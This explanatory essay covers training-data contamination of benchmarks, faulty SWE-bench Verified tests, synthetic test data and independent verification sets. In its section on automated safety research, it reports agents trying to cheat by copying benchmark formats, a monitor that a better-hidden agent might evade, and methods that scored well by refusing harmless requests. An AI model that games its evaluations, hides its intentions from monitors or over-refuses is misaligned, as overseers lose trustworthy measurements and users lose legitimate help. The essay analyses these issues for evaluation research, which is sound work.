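In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how often training data overlaps with test items and how much this matters. They searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same problem as a test item, pose a more general version of it, or supply the key idea for solving it.

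Researchers converted all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data into numerical vectors. For each test item, they retrieved the training examples with the most similar vectors, and a language model judged whether these were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming-competition site. The filters that AI companies describe in their reports would have removed few of these duplicates, and no single method caught more than 6.5%.

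The CodeForces figure could be too low or too high. Spiesberger and colleagues call it a lower bound because the judge missed some duplicates and they searched only part of the data. But the judge checked 100 candidates per problem, so even a low false-alarm rate could inflate the figure. If the judge wrongly accepted 1.4% of candidates, about three-quarters of problems would have at least one false match. A rate that low could not explain why the judge marked the single closest candidate as a duplicate for 28% of the problems.

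To measure the effect on scores, they split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half only. They then tested it on the original problems from both halves and, as a control, on a different benchmark of a similar kind. MuSR consists of questions about stories that take several steps of reasoning to answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark and training data | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
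|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MuSR: similar text, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| MBPP: no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP: similar text, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

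On MuSR, accuracy rose by over 20 points even on stories that had no duplicate in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because accuracy rose across the whole benchmark but not on the control. A developer who withheld half of MuSR to check for leakage would have seen a large gain on that half and might have concluded that the model had become better at reasoning in general.

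However, the evidence that the gain was shallow is weak. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the MuSR control, which may have been too hard to show an improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training problems, and better solutions produced larger gains, so Olmo 3 may have learned a useful way of working through such stories.

The effect also varied between benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

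In a final experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues used a proportion of duplicates that they consider realistic. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated this with 500 of the examples replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR stories, four for each story in one half. After ten epochs, the models trained with duplicates were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the half without duplicates than the models trained only on ordinary examples. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained only on ordinary examples got worse during training.

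The MuSR experiment may have used too many duplicates. The estimate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples is for a single MBPP problem. If each of the roughly 420 MBPP problems had its own duplicates at that rate, they would make up about 17% of the corpus, which is implausible. The same training examples probably count as duplicates of many MBPP problems. The MuSR experiment gave every story its own four duplicates, so the training set contained more MuSR-like material than the estimate supports.

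### Redrawing names and numbers

One way to check for memorised answers is to change the details of a test question. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark from 2024, turns GSM8K problems into templates and draws new names and numbers for them. In the duck problem, Janet eats three of the 16 eggs, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. As a template, this becomes

answer = (eggs laid − eaten − baked) × price

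In the original problem, Janet has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. If she has 19 eggs, eats 5, bakes with 6 and charges $3, she makes $24. Changing Janet's name leaves the answer the same, while changing the numbers alters it in a known way. Both are metamorphic relations, and a program can use them to produce as many versions of the problem as the tester wants.

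A model that remembers "18" will fail the new version. Suppose a model solves a share s of the redrawn problems, and memory rescues a share m of the original problems that it would otherwise miss. Its score on the originals is then

s + (1 − s) · m

If the model scores 70% on redrawn problems and 85% on the originals, m is 0.5, so memory would let it answer half of the original problems it couldn't otherwise solve.

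This assumes that the two sets are equally hard. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder even for a model that has memorised nothing, and careless draws can produce absurd problems, such as one where Janet uses more eggs than her ducks lay. The new numbers should be about as large as the old ones, and testers should check that the problems still make sense. With 100 problems and a score near 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so a small drop on one set of draws could easily be chance. Testers can reduce this noise by averaging over many draws, but the original problems are still a single draw.

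A steady score gives only limited reassurance, because a model that had memorised that the duck problem calls for two subtractions and a multiplication would get every redrawn version right. If a developer trained a model on 100,000 problems generated from the templates, the model could memorise the structure of each problem in this way. Fresh draws would then measure only whether it could apply familiar formulas to new numbers. Testing more than that would require new problems with different structures.

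### Flawed tests and exposure in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows why it is important to separate leakage from other faults in a benchmark. It contains 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, and a model passes a task if its code change passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported two faults that tend to push scores in opposite directions.

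Some hidden tests reject correct solutions, which lowers scores. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required particular details of the code, such as a function name that the task description never mentions. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. The rest had other problems.

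The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model struggled with them. But the 82 tasks in that 59.4% alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

The second fault is that models had seen some of the tasks in training, which can raise scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to find out what they had memorized. Each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest examples to confirm that it hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points the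 exposure added to any model's score.

The two faults also interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the software being fixed, had added this parameter in a later version. The faulty test made the task depend on memory rather than programming skill, so exposure helped most on tasks with faulty tests.

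The benchmark has bad tests, and its tasks have appeared in training data. Fixing either problem would leave the other. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels it "Flawed".

### Safety training aimed at failed evaluations

Safety researchers also retrain models in response to failed tests. If a model flatters users, for example, they might train it on examples of honest disagreement. AI agents can now do this work themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tuned language models to fix safety failures and reduced the models' failure rates on evaluations aimed at those failures.

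*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests whether the improvement extends beyond those evaluations. Anthropic released a version of the paper in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, one kind at a time. In each round, the agents proposed a training method, wrote the code and built the data, and a separate program scored the trained model and returned the result. They typically ran about 150 rounds for each kind of misbehaviour.

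Chen and colleagues gave the agents the names of three to five guiding benchmarks and the scores, but not the test questions. Another model checked the agents' code and rejected any that used benchmark data. The researchers kept one more benchmark for each misbehaviour secret from the agents. The table shows five of the ten.

| Misbehaviour | Guiding benchmarks | Withheld benchmark | What was new |
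|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a user's false belief | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | New questions, with several rounds of pushback |
| Lying under pressure | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench | New reasons to deceive |
| Making unsupported claims | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Seeking power | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | MACHIAVELLI | Different games from the same benchmark |
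| Violating privacy | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench | A different privacy law, same benchmark |

For each guiding benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of many noisy measurements.

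On the withheld benchmarks, the method with the highest guiding score beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the agents had not merely fitted the guiding benchmarks. But beating an untrained model is a weak test, and it doesn't show how much of the gain carried over. Chen and colleagues also chose withheld benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the guiding ones, so a method that stops a model from lying under pressure might still do nothing when a user instructs it to lie.

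They then used the withheld benchmarks to pick one of the leading methods for further testing. They acknowledge that this turned the benchmarks into validation data. The final test was Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios, converses with the model under test and grades its behaviour. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every misbehaviour and conversation length. Claude models designed the training and also ran and graded these conversations, so the training and the test may share blind spots.

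For two kinds of misbehaviour examined more closely, higher scores on the guiding benchmarks came with better results on Petri only up to a point. Methods in the middle of the ranking achieved almost all of the improvement on Petri, and the best methods added little. The later gains on the guiding benchmarks may therefore have been largely specific to those benchmarks.

Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When agents worked with only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material that a model processes), their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two other benchmarks that guided the main experiment, it closed one gap by 2.0% and widened the other by 11.9%. Three teams that each worked with a single benchmark for refusing harmful requests improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference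 on average on three others.

Models could also score well on a single benchmark by refusing too much. On HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. One model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

All ten main methods also lowered scores on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions about format. Five of them lowered scores by between 9.5 and 12 points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, but their check used only 200 questions and could miss a drop of 11 points or more.

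Some agents tried to copy the benchmarks anyway. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in ten of these the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format. None of the 39 became a reported method. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so it might have missed an agent that hid its intentions better.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the agent used Petri to guide its work from the start, so the 65% comes from the same audit whose score the agent was trying to raise. This is weaker evidence than the Petri results in the main experiment, where the agents never saw the audit.

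### Telling skill from recall

Gains from training on items similar to test items can reflect real learning. For example, a model trained on hundreds of short programming exercises may become better at programming. Spiesberger and colleagues' MBPP results support this. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy on HumanEval, the control, from 55.3% to 67.0%, while training on exact copies did not raise it. However, the gain is only about twice its standard error, and some of the training problems may also have duplicated HumanEval problems, since both benchmarks contain elementary Python exercises.

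A tester can separate the possibilities by measuring the model on four sets of questions before and after training. The sets are the original test items whose duplicates were in the training data, redrawn versions of those items, untouched items from the same benchmark, and new items from an unrelated source that test the same skill.

| What the model learned | Original items | Redrawn versions | Untouched items | Unrelated source |
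|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular answers | Rises | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Solutions to particular problems | Rises | Rises | Flat | Flat |
| Habits that suit one benchmark | Rises | Rises | Rises | Flat |
| A broader skill | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Real models will often show a mixture, so the sizes of the gains matter as well as their direction. Good worked solutions could produce a gain by themselves, so the comparison also needs a second copy of the model, trained for just as long on other problems with solutions of the same quality.

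Test questions from an unrelated source can show whether a model learned a skill or only a habit specific to the benchmark, provided that an improvement would show up in the score. Before training, the model should score well above chance on these questions but well below 100%. The control for MuSR failed this requirement, so it is unclear whether Olmo 3 became better at reasoning about stories or only at MuSR. Researchers also need to check the new questions for semantic duplicates in the training data, because a string search would miss them.

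## Estimating real performance from synthetic test inputs

Synthetic test inputs can give misleading results even when a model has trained on nothing like them. They may be easier than the inputs users send, or hard for different reasons. A synthetic test might also rank models correctly while overstating how well all of them would do in use, so evidence of a correct ranking doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

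### Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The synthetic conditions altered existing test pictures with style transfer, adversarial perturbations or one of 38 kinds of distortion. The natural conditions used unaltered pictures from other sources, such as ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set.

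A more accurate classifier usually does better on every test set, which can look like robustness. Suppose one model scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on a new one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the new set, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To correct for this, Taori and colleagues took 78 classifiers with no special robustness training and fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the new set from ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is how far it exceeds the prediction:

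ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one. If classifiers that score 80% on the ordinary set typically score 69% on the new one, a model that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

On ImageNetV2, the curve fitted the 78 classifiers almost perfectly. Most of the remaining models had some form of robustness training or extra data. Among these remaining models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to distortions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial perturbations. Several models had gained a lot on altered images but almost nothing on the new photographs in ImageNetV2.

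There were exceptions. Some classifiers trained on far larger collections gained 1 to 2 points of effective robustness, although one trained on 300 million pictures gained none. DeepAugment with AugMix, which also did well on the dissimilar distortions, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test that takes the worst result among neighbouring video frames. But adversarial training lowered the actual accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on that test by 8.5 points on average, because it reduced their ordinary accuracy so much.

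These correlations are for averages over many distortions, and Taori and colleagues note that particular distortions might be more predictive. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur tracked robustness to natural shifts better than most, but classifiers trained on those two distortions were not substantially more robust to the natural shifts.

### Choosing distortions that predict more

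Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for selections of synthetic distortions that better predict robustness on natural test sets. They sorted 40 distortions into six groups by how much they overlap. Two distortions overlap if training a network on either one makes it more robust to the other. They then assembled thousands of small benchmarks from these groups. Using 21 models, they measured how well the accuracy a model lost on each benchmark predicted the accuracy it lost on five natural test sets. A benchmark's predictive power depended on how many groups it drew on, how evenly it drew on them, and how many distortions it contained.

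| Criterion | Benchmarks compared | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 6 distortions from two groups, or from all six | 0.668, 0.716 |
| Balance | 12 distortions from six groups, very unevenly or evenly | 0.680, 0.740 |
| Size | 6 distortions or 18, evenly from six groups | 0.716, 0.748 |

The best selections improved only modestly on ImageNet-C, which had a mean correlation of 0.702. On ImageNetV2 they did worse than ImageNet-C, with a correlation of 0.785 against 0.857, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89. Comparing two benchmarks on the same models is more precise than this interval suggests, but the differences are still small for 21 models.

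The two studies' results for ImageNetV2 seem contradictory, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.857 for standard distortions. The studies used different sets of models, but I expect the difference in measures matters more.

Laugros and colleagues used the fall in accuracy without subtracting the fall that a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. Better classifiers tend to lose less accuracy on both kinds of test, so the two falls can correlate even if robustness training contributes nothing. They report that their models had comparable ordinary accuracy, but those models range from the small ResNet-18 to networks many times its size.

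Which measure is more useful depends on the decision. Someone choosing between finished models may not care whether the better one performs well because of accuracy or robustness, but the correction is necessary for judging whether an augmentation method adds robustness.

### Real fog and synthetic fog

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of synthetic distortions and real conditions on models that label every pixel of a road scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. It tests models all trained on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street pictures. The test images are Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C distortions, and real pictures of similar streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

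| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 distortions | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, since the standard brightness distortion makes pictures lighter. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that synthetic distortions are a reliable proxy and that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. Their fog and night results are evidence against relying on that proxy for a particular condition. They also didn't correct for ordinary accuracy, so part of the 0.759 may reflect better models doing better everywhere.

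A high correlation between synthetic and real scores would not show how high the real scores are. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower in real snow than in synthetic snow, the correlation would still be 1.

### Tests made by current generators

A classifier's score on pictures from a modern image generator can be just as misleading as its score on distorted pictures, even though the generated ones look much more like photographs. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) used a model to caption 10,400 real ImageNet pictures of big cats and bears, then gave the captions to four recent generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. They deliberately trained a two-class classifier on generated pictures with correct labels and real pictures with reversed labels. It misclassified as few as 0.5% of generated test pictures and 99.25%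 of real ones.

As Odunlami and colleagues acknowledge, no ordinary training run would produce such a classifier. But it shows that a classifier with a near-perfect score on generated pictures can have almost any score on real ones. This is possible because the two kinds of picture differ enough for a network to tell them apart almost perfectly, so a classifier can learn a different rule for each.

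Synthetic test inputs predicted real performance far better for ordinary classifiers. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 architectures on generated pictures alone, and the models' errors on generated and real test pictures were positively correlated, with an r² of up to 0.92. This is encouraging for ranking models, but it comes from only one easy task. It also may not hold for models trained on real pictures and tested on generated ones.

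Synthetic language tests can also preserve the ranking of models while misstating how well they perform. *SHELF* (2026) cites an experiment by Gill and colleagues in which a language model wrote new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. The new items met the guidelines for valid questions but were easier for models than the human-written originals. *SHELF* also cites a study in which model-written tests based on real documents reproduced the rankings from human-written ones. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), language models graded both synthetic proofs and human-curated ones. Results on the two sets correlated at 0.89, but agreement with the correct grades was 0.07 lower on the human-curated set, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) likewise found that models are substantially worse at grading real students' mathematical reasoning than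 model-written solutions.

Rankings based on synthetic inputs can also be wrong, depending on what is being compared. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) tested systems that look up documents before answering. Retrieval settings ranked much the same on synthetic questions as on human ones, but rankings of the language models that write the answers were inconsistent. The synthetic questions were simpler and more specific, and GPT-4o wrote them, which may have favoured its style of answer.

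Agreement between results on natural and synthetic inputs can also be hard to confirm, because natural inputs are scarce. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) gave 13 models 27 natural and 282 synthetic cases of conflicting information. The models recognised 36.0% of the natural conflicts and 32.2% of the synthetic ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the significance test treats the 13 models as the sample and ignores the small number of natural cases. For a single model, 27 cases give a standard error of about 9 points, so a difference in difficulty of several points could go undetected. Faithfulness to the documents did differ clearly, at 0.827 on natural conflicts and 0.684 on synthetic ones.

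### Generating test data for small groups

A real test set may contain too few people from a small group to measure a model's accuracy on that group precisely. If it contains 20 people from a minority and the model is correct for 80% of that minority, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 9 percentage points. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing on generated records instead. Its method, 3S Testing, is designed for tabular data such as medical or financial records. It trains a generator on the real test set, uses it to produce many records for the group, and measures the model's accuracy on those records.

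The generator has no outside information, but it can make better use of the test set. If income depends on education in much the same way for every group, the generator can learn that relationship from everyone and apply it to the 20 people. The estimate then has two sources of error:

estimate − true accuracy = (accuracy under the generator − true accuracy) + sampling noise

Generating more records shrinks the noise towards zero but does not change the term in brackets, which can be as large as the total variation distance between generated and real records within the group. The method therefore replaces a noisy estimate with a steadier one that may be biased, which helps only when the bias is smaller than the noise it removes.

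In van Breugel and colleagues' experiments, generated records often gave more accurate performance estimates than the real test set alone. The researchers checked the estimates against nearly true accuracies, which they computed from a large held-back set of real records. For groups defined by two features, such as race and sex, the average error was 11.9 points with generated records and 20.3 with the real test set alone. Combining the generated records with the real test set also worked well.

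An appendix shows that the method can fail badly. On census data, estimates from the best of three generators were off by 0.3 to 3 points for four racial groups but by 17.6 points for the fifth, which made up 9% of the data. The test set had about 2,100 records, so roughly 190 came from that group, and using those real records alone would have given a standard error of at most 3.6 points. The other two generators were off by 16 to 38 points on every group, although one of them scored only slightly worse than the best on a common measure of distance from real data. All three generators were trained with fixed settings, and tuning might have helped.

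To warn users of such errors, 3S Testing can train several generators from different random starts and report the mean of their estimates plus or minus two standard deviations. These intervals were narrower than the usual intervals from real test data and contained the true value more often. But generators with the same design, trained on the same records, can make the same mistake, and the spread of their estimates would not reveal it. The intervals were too wide to be much use for groups with fewer than ten real records, and for large groups the real data already gave good enough estimates.

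Van Breugel and colleagues also use the method to predict performance in a new population. They trained models on American prostate-cancer patients and estimated their accuracy on British ones, using only the British distributions of a few features, such as age. The generator filled in the rest of each record from American data. These estimates were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 25.8 points when accuracy on the American test set was used as the estimate.

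This works only if patients who match on the known features are otherwise alike in both countries, including in how likely they are to die. American data can't be used to check whether that is true. The researchers also removed one possible difference between the countries by selecting equal numbers of patients who died and who survived from each, whereas 94% survived in the full American data. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) derives bounds for estimates of this general kind, and these bounds also depend heavily on the quality of the generator.

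### Correcting an automatic score with human labels

Another way to get more from a small labelled sample is to keep the inputs real and automate the scoring. A language model can mark thousands more answers than people have time to read, but its marks may be too high or too low. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people about which model was better in 132 of 136 pairings, but its average mark was 33.4%, compared with 39.7% from people. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), by contrast, a language model rated search results as slightly more relevant than people did.

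Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a way to measure this bias and remove it. The tester averages the automatic score over many inputs, then adds the average human-minus-automatic difference from a small labelled sample:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − f(Xⱼ))

Here f is the automatic score, X̃ᵢ are the N unlabelled inputs, and Yⱼ are the human scores on the n labelled inputs Xⱼ.

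Suppose an automatic scorer accepts 92% of a model's answers on 10,000 inputs. On 400 other inputs, people mark the answers too:

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer accepts | 336 | 28 |
| Scorer rejects | 8 | 28 |

The scorer accepts 91% of these answers and people accept 86%. It wrongly accepts 7% and wrongly rejects 2%, so its acceptance rate is 5 points too high. The estimate is 92 − 5 = 87%.

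The 95% margin depends on the variance of the scorer's errors and the variance of its scores:

1.96 · √(σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N)

The error f − Y is 1 for 7% of answers, −1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.09 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The variance of the scores is 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.0875/400 + 0.0736/10,000), or about 2.9 points. The 400 human labels alone would give an estimate of 86%, with a margin of 3.4 points. A tester using only human labels would need about 530 of them to reach a margin of 2.9 points, so the 10,000 automatic scores replace roughly 130 human labels.

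The saving is modest, and scoring a million inputs would hardly increase it, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400. The correction matters more. Without it, the tester would report 92% with a margin of only half a point, implying a failure rate of 8% when the best estimate is 13%.

A poor scorer can make the margin wider than it would be with human labels alone. If it wrongly accepted 9% of answers and wrongly rejected 5%, the margin would be 3.7 points. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by using the data to choose a weight between 0 and 1 for the automatic scores. A weight of 0 ignores the scores, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the worked example, the best weight is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 86.7% with a margin of 2.8 points.

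### Why both samples must be real

The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled inputs are both random draws from the population the tester cares about, such as all questions users send. It also assumes that developers did not tune the scorer on those inputs. If they had adjusted its instructions until it agreed with the 400 human labels, the measured bias would be too small.

Synthetic inputs break the first assumption. Suppose the 10,000 inputs come from a generator while the 400 are real, and the synthetic questions are easier, so the scorer accepts 96% of the answers to them. The formula gives 96 − 5 = 91%, which is 4 points too high, and the margin doesn't account for this error. The human labels correct for the scorer's mistakes on real questions, but not for the difference in difficulty.

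The scorer accepts 96% of answers to invented questions but 91% of answers to real ones, and the tester could subtract the difference. That brings the estimate to 86%, the same as the human labels alone gave, so the invented questions have contributed nothing. If people labeled 400 invented questions instead, the calculation would be valid again, but it would only estimate how the model does on the generator's questions. Distorted copies of real inputs have the same limitation unless users' inputs are distorted in the same way and equally often.

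### Finding failures and estimating their rate

How often an input occurs in real use matters little for finding failures. If an altered picture of a stop sign is still clearly a stop sign and a classifier labels it a speed limit sign, the classifier has a fault, however rare such pictures are. The tester only has to check that the expected answer is right.

Synthetic tests are also well suited to comparing models on a stated change, because every model sees the same altered inputs. Natural photographs that vary only one condition at a time would be hard to collect. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) compares 11 models that take both pictures and text, using 133 settings: 42 distortions at three severities each, and 7 that are either on or off. The comparison is fair for those 133 settings, and larger models were not consistently more robust.

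A failure rate in use requires more than that, because it depends on how often each condition occurs:

failure rate = Σ P(condition) · P(failure given condition)

Suppose a classifier fails on 30% of foggy pictures and 2% of clear ones. If 1% of users' pictures are foggy, it fails on 2.3% of all their pictures. If 10% are foggy, it fails on 4.8%. A synthetic test can't supply the share of foggy pictures, and the 30% may also be wrong if it comes from artificial fog. The calculation also leaves out any condition the tester didn't think to simulate. A random sample of real inputs with checked answers contains all these conditions in their actual proportions, so an estimate of the failure rate in use has to start from such a sample.

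## Keeping an independent verification set

A random sample of real inputs stops giving a fair estimate of the failure rate once developers have used it to build or choose the model. Safety guidance in several industries therefore recommends keeping some data out of development, but as of October 2026, little of it is legally binding.

### What assurance guidance requires

AMLAS is a method developed at the University of York for showing that a machine-learning component is safe enough to use. It has detailed rules on who may see which data, and developers who follow it divide their data into three sets.

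| Data set | Purpose | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | Training and tuning models | Yes |
| Internal test data | Checking candidate models and choosing between them | Yes |
| Verification data | Testing the chosen model once developers consider it fit for release | No |

Only the verification data can give an unbiased final score, because developers use the internal test data to choose the model.

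Under AMLAS, verification must be "sufficiently independent from the development activities", and the team has to log how it kept the verification data from the developers. How much separation is needed depends on how critical the model is. For example, the data might come from a different hospital, and a separate team or organisation might run the tests. The data is withheld because developers can usually find a model that handles one known example without fixing the wider fault behind it.

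AMLAS is voluntary, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives similar advice in its 2022 guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical scans. The guidance recommends test data "independent and sequestered from the data on which you developed and trained" the software. It also recommends that companies fix the scoring method and main measures before they collect the test data. Although this advice is nonbinding, a company still has to convince the FDA that its product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The agency's broader principles for machine learning in medical devices, published with Canadian and British regulators in 2021, also call for independent training and test sets.

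For road vehicles, the main document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It is voluntary guidance, and ISO explains that AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements. Independence is one of the properties it says datasets should have. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) explain this as preventing information from passing between datasets through shared sources or collection methods. Two common violations they give are putting consecutive video frames in different sets and collecting all the data on the same streets in the same weather.

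The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The proposed rules aren't binding until the EU adopts them.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act is law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Once they do, training, validation and testing data will have to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". *Testing data* (Sayssa, 2025) defines testing data as data used to provide an "independent evaluation" of a system before it goes on the market. Article 10 doesn't specify who may see the test data or how often developers may use it.

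An amending law postponed these duties in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in products such as medical devices. For cars and aircraft, the Act relies mainly on separate laws for each industry, so Article 10 will not directly bind the maker of a road-sign classifier for cars.

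### Splitting the drives first

Suppose a developer wants a classifier for 43 types of road sign and has camera pictures from 1,000 drives. The developer should assign each whole drive to training, tuning or verification before making any transformed copies. Otherwise the verification set could contain a blurred copy of a training picture, or the next frame of the same video.

If several drives follow the same road, splitting the data by drive can put the same stop sign, with the same tree behind it, in both the training and verification sets. The developer should therefore use the location data to keep all drives through one area in the same set, ideally reserving whole towns for verification.

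Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of two datasets for systems that map the road as a car drives. In both datasets, the same places often appeared in the training and test data. When the researchers split the data so that the locations didn't overlap, performance dropped significantly, and some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best became doubtful.

The next step is to divide the transformations and the image generators. One possible plan is:

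| Set | Drives | Transformations | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 800 | Rotation, brightness, noise | A |
| Tuning | 100 | The same, plus objects partly hiding the sign | A |
| Verification | 100 | Rotation, brightness, noise, plus water drops on the lens and low-sun glare | B |

Water drops and glare are the withheld families. In experiments with image distortions and with language tests, gains on covered changes could shrink or vanish on withheld ones. The developer should check how similar the withheld and covered families are in their effect on a network, as well as in how they look to a person. Glare might affect a network's features much as a brightness change does, in which case it belongs with the covered changes.

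People should also check that the transformations preserve the labels. Mirroring turns a "left turn" sign into a "right turn" sign, and enough water on the lens can make a 30 indistinguishable from an 80.

Pictures from generator B test whether the classifier depends on the quirks of generator A. Both generators should produce the same kinds of scene, such as signs in heavy rain. If A made only rain and B only snow, a lower score on B's pictures could come from the change in generator or the change in weather. B should also not be a retrained version of A, since the two would probably share many flaws.

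### Checking for copies and sealing the set

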